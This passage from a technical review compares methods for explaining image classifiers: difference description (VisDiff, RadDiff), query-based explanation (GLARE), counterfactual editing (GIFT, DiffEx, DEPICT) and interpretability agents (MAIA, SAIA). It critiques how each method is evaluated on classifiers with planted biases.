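The published text of the reports is more informative than the scores. The two reports on the unbalanced classifier lean towards "biased" and the two on the balanced classifier lean towards "not biased", so all four verdicts fit the training data. Both reports on the unbalanced classifier also get the direction of the gender imbalance right. Four random guesses would all be correct one time in 16, so the verdicts are some evidence, but not a lot, that the method picks up the planted bias.

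The reasons are much weaker than the verdicts. For the male-heavy 20–29 class, the report lists skin tone first and idealised facial features next. Gender comes last, as a "slight focus" on male subjects that "could suggest" a bias. Someone who didn't know the answer would probably conclude that the classifier had a problem with skin tone, though nobody planted one. The pattern may come from the faces that the diffusion model tends to draw, and the instruction to describe ethnicity would have ensured that it reached the language model writing the report.

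For the female-heavy 50–59 class, the report mentions the predominance of women in the same sentence as lighter skin. Its main criticism is that the pictures show "youthful characteristics", which is odd for people in their fifties. An imbalance between men and women doesn't by itself make a class look young, but the two could be connected. If the classifier had learned that women tend to be in the older group, it might have classified pictures of young women as 50–59, and the youthful faces would be a symptom of the planted bias. Identifying that would have been an excellent finding, but the report instead attributes the youthfulness to social standards that equate youth with attractiveness, and 50 captions of generated faces can't be evidence for that.

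Three of the four reports also mention neutral expressions, including both reports on the 50–59 class. Whatever the cause, a trait that appears for both classes and both classifiers can't explain what distinguishes one class or classifier from the other. The language model couldn't detect this overlap because it received images for only one class of one classifier at a time.

### Describing a difference instead of a set

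In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) argue that a description of a set of pictures is either trivial, such as "there are cars", or unmanageably long unless the set is compared with a reference set. The comparison shows which properties are worth mentioning.

The standard method for this is VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced. It takes two sets of pictures, A and B, and looks for descriptions that are true more often in A. First it draws 20 pictures at random from each set, captions them, and has GPT-4 propose ten differences based on the captions. It does this three times with new samples, which gives up to 30 candidates. Then CLIP measures how well each candidate fits every picture in both sets. In its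 simplest form, the score of a candidate y is

s(y) = average of v(x, y) over A − average of v(x, y) over B

where v(x, y) is how well the text y fits the picture x. Suppose A holds 50 pictures for the 20–29 class and B holds 50 for the 50–59 class, and v is 1 if the text fits and 0 if it doesn't. If "a man" fits 45 pictures in A and 15 in B, it scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If "a neutral expression" fits 40 and 41, it scores −0.02 and drops out. CLIP's measurements are graded, so Dunlap and colleagues actually rank candidates by how often a random picture from A fits the text better than a random picture from B. They discard candidates for which the two sets don't differ significantly.

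DEXTER's report stage has no counterpart to this ranking, so it doesn't check its proposed descriptions against the images. On the hardest part of VisDiff's benchmark, which has 50 pairs of image sets with known differences, ranking raised the share of cases where the correct description came first from 54% to 61%, and the share where it was in the top five from 68% to 80%. The benchmark also has 50 easy pairs, such as dogs and cats in a park, where VisDiff's first description was correct 88% of the time. When people wrote their own descriptions, 76% of the benchmark's answers matched something they had written.

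Dunlap and colleagues also ran a control of the kind that DEXTER's similarity score lacks. They swapped pictures between A and B until both sets had the same mixture, leaving no difference to find, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When 30% of the pictures were in the wrong set, accuracy fell only to 49%, from 63% for clean sets.

VisDiff still depends on captions. It failed to tell cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because the captions were too generic, and it once proposed the repetition of the word "bonsai" as a difference, which described the captions rather than the pictures. CLIP also handles position poorly, as in "a plant to the left of the couch". Sampling can also miss rare patterns. If a pattern appears in 5% of the pictures, a random sample of 20 contains no example of it about 36% of the time.

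Results on chest X-rays show how much the captioner matters. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied VisDiff to 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, and its first description was correct for about 2% of the pairs. A captioner trained on chest X-rays raised this to 10%, and a medical replacement for CLIP raised it to 29%. Their full system, which also processes the images directly and refines its proposals over several rounds, reached 47%. A DEXTER report on a medical classifier would presumably also be less accurate if a general-purpose model wrote the captions.

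### From a difference to a classifier

VisDiff describes differences between two sets of pictures, and a classifier affects the result only by determining which pictures go in each set. Dunlap and colleagues put ImageNet photographs that both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 misclassified in set A, and photographs that both classified correctly in set B. One of the two highest-ranked descriptions was "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used a separate program to detect people in photographs from classes where roughly half the photographs included people. ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on photographs with people and 70.0% accurate on those without, while ResNet-101 was 68.8% and 72.3% accurate, respectively.

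The check is valuable because it doesn't rely on captions or CLIP. But the effect is small and only a correlation. Having people in the photograph may confuse the classifiers, or photographs with people may show the object smaller or half hidden behind a hand.

The method can also compare two classifiers. Dunlap and colleagues took the 100 classes on which CLIP most outperforms ResNet-50 and compared the photographs that only CLIP classified correctly with all the others. The top differences included close-ups of everyday objects and visible brand names or product labels. For "tobacco shop", where CLIP's accuracy was 96% and ResNet-50's was 50%, the top difference was a sign hanging from a building. This makes sense, since CLIP can partly read text in pictures.

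Shen and colleagues used the contrast to audit a classifier that predicts a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do. They compared X-rays the classifier labelled White with those it labelled Asian, using only labels with over 95% confidence. The two groups differed mostly in how healthy the lungs looked and in details of medical devices, such as where an implanted port ended. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian group emphasised normal findings, compared with none for the White group. Shen and colleagues conclude that such predictions are driven largely by cues unrelated to biology.

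I think that goes further than the comparison allows. The two groups of patients may differ in these ways throughout the hospital's records, so the descriptions could be much the same whether or not the classifier used those differences. It would help to compare White patients whom the classifier labelled with high confidence to White patients it labelled with low confidence. Both sets would share whatever is common among White patients at that hospital, so any remaining difference would be more likely to reflect what the classifier responds to.

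The reference set determines what a description can contain. Pictures for "dog sled" would probably stand out for dogs and snow when compared with pictures of all other ImageNet classes, but only for dogs when compared with pictures for "ski".

### Asking questions of many local explanations

In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) argue that people usually have a particular question about a classifier, such as whether it relies on snow to recognise wolves, and rarely want a summary of the whole classifier. Their system answers such questions by counting.

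GLARE starts with local explanations. For each photograph, an existing method finds small sets of objects that are enough for the classifier's decision, such as "bed and wall" for a photograph labelled "bedroom". GLARE stores these sets in a database. When a user asks a question, a language model turns it into a database query by choosing one of 24 templates and filling in the class and object names. Another language model puts the resulting numbers into a sentence, and the user also sees photographs with the important objects highlighted. No language model has to estimate how often something occurs, and users can trace a percentage back to the photographs behind it.

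The system's weak point is translating questions into queries. Vasu and Mangannavar tested it on explanations of a scene classifier, and 95.2% of its queries returned the right result when the questions resembled those in its training data. That fell to 45.1% for unfamiliar phrasings of the same kinds of question, 19.5% for questions that needed a new type of query, and 12% for informal phrasings ("yo how many"). In nearly all of these failures, the system still ran a valid query. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, because the system falls back on the closest template it has learned. But the user gets a correct statistic for a different question, with no warning that the question has changed.

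These percentages measure whether the system understood the question, not whether the stored explanations accurately describe the classifier. Vasu and Mangannavar give two fidelity scores for the explanations, 0.113 and 0.992, but don't explain how to read them.

The wording can also mislead. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, the system answered that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)", followed by sofas. This sounds like a fact about living rooms, but the database is supposed to record what mattered to the classifier. The 80% also represents just 12 of 15 photographs.

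### What each method needs

| | DEXTER's report | VisDiff | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | None, because it generates its own | Two sets, real or generated | Photographs with named objects |
| From the classifier | Its weights | Its labels or scores, to form the sets | A local explanation for each photograph |
| Source of the words | Captioner and language model | Captioner and language model | Fixed list of object and class names |
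| Support for a statement | 50 captions | Fit to all pictures in both sets | Counts over photographs |

GLARE requires the most preparation and gives the answers that are easiest to check, but only about objects on its list. For example, a query can't return snow unless someone has marked it in the photographs. DEXTER needs only the network and about ten minutes of computing per class.

DEXTER's pictures could also serve as input to VisDiff, which would add a comparison without requiring photographs. For the FairFace experiment, set A could hold pictures made for the 50–59 class of the unbalanced classifier, and set B pictures made for the same class of the balanced one. The diffusion model's own tendencies would largely cancel out, as in DiG-IN's comparison of two classifiers. Each set would have to combine several searches, because two searches can produce different words by chance even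 for the same classifier. If "a woman" then ranked first among the differences, it would be much better evidence of the planted bias than half a sentence in a report that also mentions skin tone and youth as causes.

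## What do edited images reveal that newly generated ones do not?

Comparing an edited photograph with its original shows how much the edit changed the classifier's output. Suppose the "dog sled" logit of a photograph is 14, and an editing program replaces the snow with grass but leaves the sled, the dogs and the driver alone. If the logit falls to 9, snow contributed 5 points more than grass in this photograph. We can't tell how much each part of a newly generated picture contributed to its high logit, because there is no original to compare it with.

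Snow and sleds tend to appear together in unedited photographs, so even a large number of these can't substitute for edited images. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) argue in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* that, for this reason, explanations based purely on observed data can't reliably give a feature's effect.

Researchers use edits in two ways. They can start from a word such as "snow", change that part of the picture, and measure the classifier's response. Or they can search for a counterfactual image without choosing in advance what to change. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes this as finding the minimal change to the input that would change the prediction. The search can reveal a pattern nobody suspected, but someone still has to work out what changed in the image.

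The smallest change in pixel values that changes a classifier's output is usually invisible noise of the kind that spoils activation maximisation. Most counterfactual methods therefore allow only changes that an image generator can produce, such as a new object or a different surface.

### When an edit changes two things

The program that replaces the snow with grass may also brighten the dogs' coats or remove the driver's hood. The 5-point drop then reflects the combined effect of all these changes. Editing more photographs averages out random side effects, but not systematic ones. If the hood always disappears with the snow, even a thousand pairs of photographs won't show how much of the drop is due to each.

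Restricting the edit to part of the picture helps. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* describes a method that lets the user mark a region containing only the factor of interest, and the generator repaints only that region. The hood would then remain, but the colour and texture of the ground would still change together. A sensible control is to have the same program repaint the snow as snow. If the logit falls by 4 points even then, most of the original drop came from the repainting.

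Parafita and Vitrià don't treat all side effects as errors. They want edits to follow a causal model of the data, which specifies how a change in one factor affects the others. Under such a model, removing the snow might also remove the driver's hood, because drivers don't wear hoods in summer. The picture would be more realistic and would help predict how the classifier behaves in summer. But keeping the hood is better for deciding whether the word "snow" describes what the classifier responds to, even if the picture looks odd.

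### From pairs of images to a rule

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, use edits both to find explanations and to test them. They search for counterfactual images, describe the differences in words, and then test those descriptions with targeted edits.

They use the classifier's gradients to generate a counterfactual for each picture in a set. For street scenes and simple computer-generated scenes they use *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which can change the position and style of individual objects. For faces they use ACE, which relies on a diffusion model and can't test whether an object's position matters.

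Next, a vision-language model receives each pair and lists the differences, for example that the leftmost lane was clear and now has a taxi. A language model then receives all the lists, along with the direction in which each decision changed, and proposes explanations that fit many pairs. A single pair is usually ambiguous. If the decision changed when a red metal ball turned brown, the classifier may respond to red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. Over many pairs, only the relevant property should keep recurring.

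This procedure gives the language models less opportunity to guess than DEXTER's report stage does. The captioner doesn't receive the classifier's decisions, and the language model that summarises the captions receives the classes only as 0 and 1, so it can't write "wrinkles" just because a class is called "old". The captioner still occasionally described changes that weren't in the pictures, which is one reason for testing the candidates afterwards.

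### Measuring a candidate's effect

The test has a cheap step and an expensive one. For the cheap step, another vision-language model records whether the concept c, such as "glasses", is present in each picture. Zablocki and colleagues then calculate

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

where H(c) is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the classifier's decision y. DI, or directed information, is 0% if the two are unrelated and 100% if the decision reveals exactly which pictures contain the concept. Despite its name, it measures only correlation.

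For the expensive step, an image editor adds the concept to every picture that lacks it and removes it from every picture that has it. Each picture now has a partner, and the causal concept effect, or CaCE, is

CaCE = average of [M(picture with c) − M(picture without c)]

where M is 1 if the classifier assigns the class and 0 if it doesn't. A second measure, PNS (the probability that c is a necessary and sufficient cause), is the share of pairs in which the classifier assigns the class with the concept but not without it. CaCE equals PNS minus the share of pairs that change in the opposite direction.

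Suppose there are 200 image pairs, each with a snowy and a snowless version of the same picture. The classifier outputs "dog sled" only for the snowy version in 60 pairs and only for the snowless version in 4. Snow makes no difference in the other 136. PNS is 60/200, or 30%, and CaCE is (60 − 4)/200, or 28%. Tests that generate entirely new images from an explanation don't produce such pairs.

### Recovering hidden rules

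Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured objects. They trained 12 classifiers, two for each of six rules such as "contains a yellow rubber object". All 12 were at least 96.3% accurate, so the correct explanations were known almost exactly. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12. The table shows the CaCE of each true rule, in per cent.

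| True rule | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Purple object | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Metal object | 24.2 | 37.4 |
| Rubber object | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Red metal object | 61.6 (combined by hand) | 70.7 |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2 | 71.7 |

The failure was on the ResNet-34 that recognises red metal objects. The language model proposed only "red object", with a CaCE of 42.9%, and "metal object", with 11.6%. Zablocki and colleagues combined the two by hand and got the true rule, which scored 61.6%. They present this as an example of how users can refine explanations, although they already knew which combination to try.

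With perfect edits, every score in the table would be close to 100%, because the classifiers follow their rules almost without error. The lower scores must therefore come mostly from the edits or from the program that checks whether the concept is present. Metal and rubber score particularly low, perhaps because a scene often contains several metal objects and an edit has to remove them all. A classifier that follows a rule almost perfectly can therefore score 30%, and comparing the scores of two concepts is unreliable if one is much harder to edit.

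Some rankings were also close. For the transformer that recognises metal objects, "metal object" scored 37.4% and "red metal object" 36.4%, a difference of about two pictures out of 200. DI separated the two far more clearly, at 83.4% and 14.7%. Ranking the candidates by DI alone would have put the true rule first in all 11 successful trials. The CLEVR experiment is good evidence that the first three stages can find a rule, but it doesn't show that the causal test improves on a correlation. This is probably because colours and materials in these scenes vary nearly independently.

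Wrong candidates can score above zero when an edit changes two things at once. For the transformer that recognises red metal objects, "cube" had a CaCE of 11.1% and "sphere" 9.6%, although the rule mentions no shape. Removing every sphere from a scene sometimes also removes a red metal object.

Zablocki and colleagues chose only rules about colour and material, because the captioner they used for CLEVR couldn't describe changes in shape or size. If a classifier had learned "contains a cube", the counterfactual images might have shown cubes appearing, but the captions would have left them out.

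### Which features make a face look old?

Features tend to occur together in photographs of faces, so a feature can correlate with a classifier's output without causing it. Zablocki and colleagues applied GIFT to a classifier that labels faces from the CelebA collection as young or old. The language model proposed 27 concepts, and six reached a DI of 15%, the threshold for testing with edits.

| Concept, by size of effect | CaCE (%) | PNS (%) | DI (%) |
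|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses with forehead and eye wrinkles | 26.8 | 28.9 | 65.6 |
| Glasses alone | 11.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5 | 7.0 | 26.4 |
| Eye wrinkles | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0 | 3.5 | 28.1 |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5 | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| Receding hairline | 2.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 |

Of the single concepts, a receding hairline had the highest correlation but the smallest effect, while glasses had the largest effect despite having nearly the lowest correlation. A report based on captions of faces labelled "old" would probably have listed the hairline first. Zablocki and colleagues suspect that the effect of glasses comes from the training photographs, in which glasses and old age tend to go together.

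Of the 21 concepts that failed at the DI stage, some seem irrelevant, such as a detailed background (0.2%) and a low camera angle (0.1%). Grey hair also failed, with 12.3%, but this means only that its correlation was too weak for GIFT to go on to measure its causal effect. DI can be low even when the classifier gives every image with a feature the same label. If 10% of the faces had grey hair, and the classifier labelled half of all faces "old", including every grey-haired one, DI would be only about 23%, and a few mistakes in detecting grey hair could push it below the threshold.

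Three of the tested concepts (the hairline, neck wrinkles and drooping eyelids) had effects of 3% or less. Zablocki and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on any single attribute, and the higher score for the combination supports this. However, the formula counts a failed edit as a lack of effect. If the editor removed only some of the neck wrinkles, or drew a receding hairline badly, that might be why the classifier's decision didn't change. The scores for metal and rubber suggest that failed edits could matter a lot.

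### A bias towards the left lane

The third experiment used driving scenes from BDD-OIA and a classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right. Zemni and colleagues had trained it with a planted bias, so that vehicles in the left lane made it predict "cannot turn right". GIFT's three main explanations for this prediction were dense traffic (CaCE 51%, PNS 53%), dense traffic in the left lane (45% and 47%) and dense traffic close to the car (27% and 29%).

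The second explanation describes the planted bias, and a reader would notice it because vehicles in the left lane shouldn't prevent a right turn. The ranking is less convincing, because adding dense traffic to a street usually puts vehicles in the left lane too. The top-scoring explanation may therefore describe the same bias in more general terms. Adding traffic to every lane except the left one would test this.

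The comparisons suggest that people and language models struggle to guess the classifier's left-lane bias. In a user study by Zemni and colleagues, participants who saw only pictures and the classifier's answers didn't find it, while 65% of those who saw counterfactual images did. A language model that knew only the classifier's task proposed biases such as time of day, weather and road signs, but not the left lane.

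GIFT also missed the bias when the language model received a separate caption for each picture instead of a list of differences. Zablocki and colleagues conclude that describing differences is essential. In the street-scene comparison, they also changed the captioning model, so caption quality could partly explain the result. On CLEVR, separate captions led to the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers.

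The number of pairs that GIFT needs depends on how noisy the captions are. Three pairs were enough on CLEVR, but the driving scenes needed at least 20. People still had to choose the combinations for the faces. Zablocki and colleagues tried having a language model use the scores to plan further tests, but found the first results unsatisfactory.

### From experts naming edits to editing names

People had to describe the differences themselves before language models could do it. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) describes an influential earlier method, StylEx. StylEx trains a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, for each classifier and finds adjustable attributes of the generated pictures that change the logit. Someone then has to look at the edits and name each attribute, for example by noticing that it adds eyeglasses. In medicine,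 that person must be an expert. In a 2023 audit of medical classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, experts named what the generated edits had changed.

Naming changes after the images are edited lets a doctor identify a change that nobody thought to list beforehand. But the name is still the doctor's interpretation of a picture. If an edit makes a patch of skin both darker and rougher and the doctor writes "darker", the high score applies to the whole edit, and the effect of darkness alone still needs a separate test.

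Kazimi and colleagues reverse the order in their system, DiffEx. A vision-language model first receives sample pictures from a domain, such as faces or retinas, and lists attributes in a hierarchy. "Mouth features" might contain "beard", which in turn contains "goatee" and "Balbo". A diffusion model then edits the attributes into photographs. The influence of an attribute s is

I(s) = average of |f(x′) − f(x)|

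where f is the logit of the class, x is a photograph and x′ is the same photograph after the edit. StylEx ranks its attributes in the same way. Because the formula ignores the direction of each change, random disturbances don't cancel out. An edit that raises the logit by 1 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an influence of 1, although its average effect is zero. GIFT's CaCE keeps the direction, so changes like these would cancel.

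Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx searches from the general to the specific. It edits each top-level group into the photographs, averages the classifier's scores for the edited versions, and keeps the few groups with the highest averages above a threshold. It then adds more specific attributes to each of these, and keeps an addition only if the average rises. This search can miss attributes that affect the score. For example, DiffEx never tries "goatee" if "mouth features" as a whole has little effect.

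On retinal scans, DiffEx found attributes such as a macular hole, while StylEx mainly found more general ones such as exudates (deposits in the retina). On leaves, DiffEx found the colour of the veins, while StylEx found the colour at the base. Kazimi and colleagues see the method's main benefits as this broader range and not having to train a generator for each classifier. But a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. The macular hole counts as evidence only if a general-purpose diffusion model can draw one correctly without changing the rest of the retina.

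The list also limits what DiffEx can find. Its vision-language model is given pictures from the domain, which should help it list visible attributes. But it isn't given the classifier's responses to those pictures, so the list could easily omit an arbitrary dependence like the one on the left lane. GIFT is less limited because the classifier's gradients determine which counterfactual images it starts from, but those images can show only changes that the generator can make.

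### Shuffling captions

*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) adapts a standard test for classifiers that work on tables. To measure how much such a classifier relies on one column, researchers shuffle the values in that column and see how far accuracy falls. Shuffling the pixels of chairs across photographs would make no sense, so *DEPICT* shuffles words in captions.

DEPICT starts from pictures whose captions list the concepts they contain. A diffusion model draws a picture from each caption, and the researchers measure the classifier's performance on these pictures, a′. They then shuffle one concept, for example by assigning "snow" to captions at random while keeping the total number of snowy captions the same. The diffusion model redraws the pictures, and the performance becomes aⱼ. The importance of concept j is

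a′ − aⱼ

averaged over many shuffles.

DEPICT generates new pictures rather than editing existing ones, so the two pictures in any pair may differ in many ways. It relies on these differences averaging out across the dataset. Jabbour and colleagues list and test three conditions for this to work. The captions must contain the relevant concepts, the classifier must do about as well on the generated pictures as on the real ones, and shuffling one concept must leave the others unchanged. They check the last condition with a separate program that detects the concepts in the pictures. If "snow" also introduces fir trees, the program should detect more trees.

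Jabbour and colleagues first tested DEPICT on pictures of circles and rectangles in three colours, using 100 classifiers that gave known weights to the six shapes. DEPICT's importance scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true weights, compared with 0.73 for LIME and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, which are both heatmap methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the heatmaps, because the researchers had to convert them into rankings by measuring how much they overlapped each shape. DEPICT also had ideal conditions, because the classifiers could use only the six shapes, all of which were in the captions, and the diffusion model had trained on 50,000 pictures of them.

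DEPICT was also tested on 15 classifiers trained to sort photographs into categories such as "home" and "hotel". Each classifier relied mainly on one concept, such as "person" or "tv". DEPICT identified the main concept for all 15, while the heatmap methods didn't.

DEPICT measures loss of performance, while GIFT measures changes in decisions, so the two can disagree. Suppose a sled classifier responds to snow, but snow is equally common in pictures with and without sleds. Shuffling the snow would change many individual decisions without lowering average accuracy, so DEPICT would rate snow as unimportant. GIFT's edits could still reveal the dependence, which is important to someone looking for irrelevant features that affect decisions.

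### Realistic pictures and informative ones

An edit can also produce a picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data, such as a face with a smudge where the glasses were. The classifier may then be responding to the smudge rather than to the missing glasses. A better generator makes such flaws rarer, but its own biases can affect the result.

Researchers working on medical images have recently disagreed about this trade-off. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that when a generator makes the counterfactual image, it is hard to tell whether the changes reflect the classifier, the generator's learned model of a normal image, or flaws in the search. The proposed method uses no generator, which removes one source of error. It looks for an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it isn't the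 most realistic example of that class. But adversarial noise also produces such images, so an auditor still needs to see a change that a doctor could describe.

Other researchers have focused on whether edited images look realistic. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists judged mammograms from which a diffusion model had removed the lesions. Each reader rated 40 full images. In a separate blind review, a radiologist often gave both real and edited mammograms 2 or 3 out of 5, so some apparent flaws may have been in the originals. These ratings help evaluate the editing model, but they don't measure what a classifier uses. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's predictions before and after the edits because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

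Editing an image in small steps can make an artefact easier to detect. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) gradually changes one property and measures how strongly the output responds. The approach extends CaCE from concepts that are present or absent to ones that vary continuously, and adds a significance test. It was tested on, among others, a cat and dog classifier whose training pictures linked the label to fur colour. If the output changes steadily as the fur darkens, a smudge in one edited picture is unlikely to be the cause. Gradual edits still cannot separate properties that change together, such as the colour of the fur and the brightness of the whole picture.

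## Can an AI agent find a classifier's dependencies by experiment?

GIFT and DiffEx follow the same sequence of steps whatever the classifier does. An interpretability agent is a language model that uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. For the "dog sled" output, it might fetch the highest-scoring photographs, list snow as a candidate because they all contain it, and generate images of sleds on grass. If the score stays high, it can drop snow and test dogs instead.

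### A language model that writes experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, apparently the first such agent that works with pictures. It consists of GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and a small library of commands. Given a question about a unit, GPT-4V writes a short Python program. A computer runs the program and returns the resulting pictures and numbers, and GPT-4V then writes another program or gives its answer.

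One command runs pictures through the unit and returns its activations. Others fetch the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most, generate pictures from a prompt, or edit a picture as instructed. MAIA can also ask a new instance of GPT-4V what a set of pictures has in common. That instance isn't shown the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias, because a model that has just proposed "snow" is more likely to mention snow again.

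Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector and a segmentation model. Each responds to a concept given in words, such as "stripes", "trains or instruments" or "a dog that has a leash". Mechanical Turk workers saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the closer description. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older captioning model that uses only top-scoring photographs, and in 53% of comparisons with human experts who had the same tools. But they preferred the experts' descriptions in 83% of comparisons with MILAN, so these results don't establish that MAIA is better than the experts.

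A more practical test used a ResNet-18 that had learned to distinguish four dog breeds. In the training pictures each breed usually appeared with a particular background, and in the test pictures the pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 units in the final layer and picked 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 units was 83.7% accurate on the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. Test accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description, so this is good evidence that the experiments found something real, though it supports MAIA's choice of units more than the wording of its descriptions.

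MAIA can also examine a class output. Rott Shaham and colleagues had it look for settings in which a ResNet-152 gives a class an unusually low probability. It found none for "flagpole". But they also report that the image generator may draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. If that happened here, MAIA compared flagpoles with flags to other flagpoles with flags, and the scores would have been uniform even if the classifier relied on the flag. The researchers warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA finds no evidence of it, and that people still need to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions based on too few pictures.

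Small samples remain a problem in later versions. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact MAIA that runs on local vision-language models and has to conclude after 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits per program.

### Testing a conclusion before reporting it

MAIA reports its conclusion as soon as it reaches one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of the conclusion. Its agent, SAIA, uses Claude Sonnet 3.5 and much the same commands as MAIA. SAIA investigates a model that scores pictures for one object, such as a vase, and looks for other attributes that raise or lower the score.

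Once SAIA has a conclusion, a separate language model writes 20 prompts. Ten describe the object with the attribute that SAIA named, and ten describe the object without it, while other details vary from prompt to prompt. An image generator draws the pictures and the target model scores them. If H is the set with the attribute and L the set without it, SAIA looks at

average of f(x) over H − average of f(x) over L

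where f(x) is the target model's score for picture x. If the difference is large enough, SAIA reports its conclusion. Otherwise it starts another round of experiments.

In the new round, Claude receives the failed conclusion, presented as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist", along with the 20 pictures, ten high-scoring real photographs and all their scores. It is instructed to group the high-scoring pictures from both sets together and look for what they share. Most investigations end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion has passed after ten, SAIA returns the one that best matched the scores. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At three rounds per class, auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about a month.

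SAIA investigated a model that detects teddy bears and first concluded that the model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. This was a reasonable guess, because classrooms are full of children. But in the pictures generated for the test, scores were highest when a child interacted directly with the bear, not in educational settings in general. SAIA therefore narrowed its hypothesis to child interaction.

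The benchmark includes a teddy bear model that gives higher scores when young people are in the image, presumably the one in this example. If so, the revision was clearly better but still not quite right. The planted rule depends on how old a face looks, so a child standing next to the bear should be enough to raise the score.

### 130 models with a planted dependence

Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies to find out how often SAIA is right. Each model combines two existing networks. The first, an object detector, scores the picture for an object such as a bench. If it finds one, the second network checks for the planted attribute, such as a beach. Pictures without the object get a low random score.

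The 18 kinds of dependence are five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella), and four groups of people: women, men, the young and the old. In 30 of the models, the dependence on a group of people is contrary to common associations, as in an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men.

A number α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the dependence. The main text describes α as a multiplication factor for the score when the attribute is missing, which would make 0.9 a very weak dependence. It also says that higher values mean a stronger one. The appendix settles the matter, because the models' accuracy drops by less than five points up to α = 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. So α must be the share taken off:

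score = O(x) if the attribute is present, and (1 − α) · O(x) if it is missing

where O(x) is the object detector's score. A bench that scores 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere when α is 0.9, and 0.4 when α is 0.5. (One line in the appendix calls α = 1 "no discount", which contradicts the rest and is probably a slip for 0.)

With planted dependencies, the right answer is known, which it isn't for real classifiers, but the task is also easier in one respect. For most of the models, the second network is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that checks pictures against a text, so the planted rule is already written as a phrase. A real classifier may be harder to describe because it may depend on a texture or a curve that has no name.

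The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, since every model it lists has a planted dependence. Nobody knows what SAIA would report about a model without one. SAIA's instructions are worded as if there is a bias to reveal, much as DEXTER is instructed to give a verdict on bias. SAIA's instructions also include two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on a beach, and both white and beach are among the planted attributes.

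### How much better are the descriptions?

Li and colleagues' main measure of a description is its predictiveness score. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, then count how many score as predicted. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, the description is right about 16 of 20 pictures, or 80%. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. It ended well above the averages for a MILAN-style description of top-scoring pictures, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and the best of ten runs of that agent.

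This is nearly the same test that SAIA has to pass before it stops. SAIA keeps revising its answer until pictures with and without the attribute score differently, so it will naturally do well when evaluated on the same comparison. Both tests can also miss the same errors. Suppose an apron detector gives higher scores to aprons worn by women, but SAIA concludes that it gives higher scores to aprons in kitchens. If the image generator tends to draw women in kitchens and men in workshops, the kitchen pictures will score higher, and the wrong description will pass both tests.

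The measure is still useful for some purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that agents which only observe behaviour don't explain a network's internal mechanisms, but their explanations are valuable if people can use them to predict behaviour on new inputs. The "kitchens" description would predict scores well as long as women and kitchens appear together, but it would fail for a man in a kitchen.

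In a second test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true description of the planted dependency and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which candidate was closer to the truth. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It chose SAIA's less often at α = 0.5.

The size of that improvement depends on the number of ties, which a forced choice doesn't record. If both descriptions were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was better for the rest, GPT-4 would choose SAIA's about 60% of the time. It would also do so if SAIA's description were better for 60% of the models and worse for 40%. In the first case self-reflection rarely matters but never hurts, while in the second it often makes the description worse. Either way, the gain in accuracy looks much smaller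 than the gain in predictiveness suggests.

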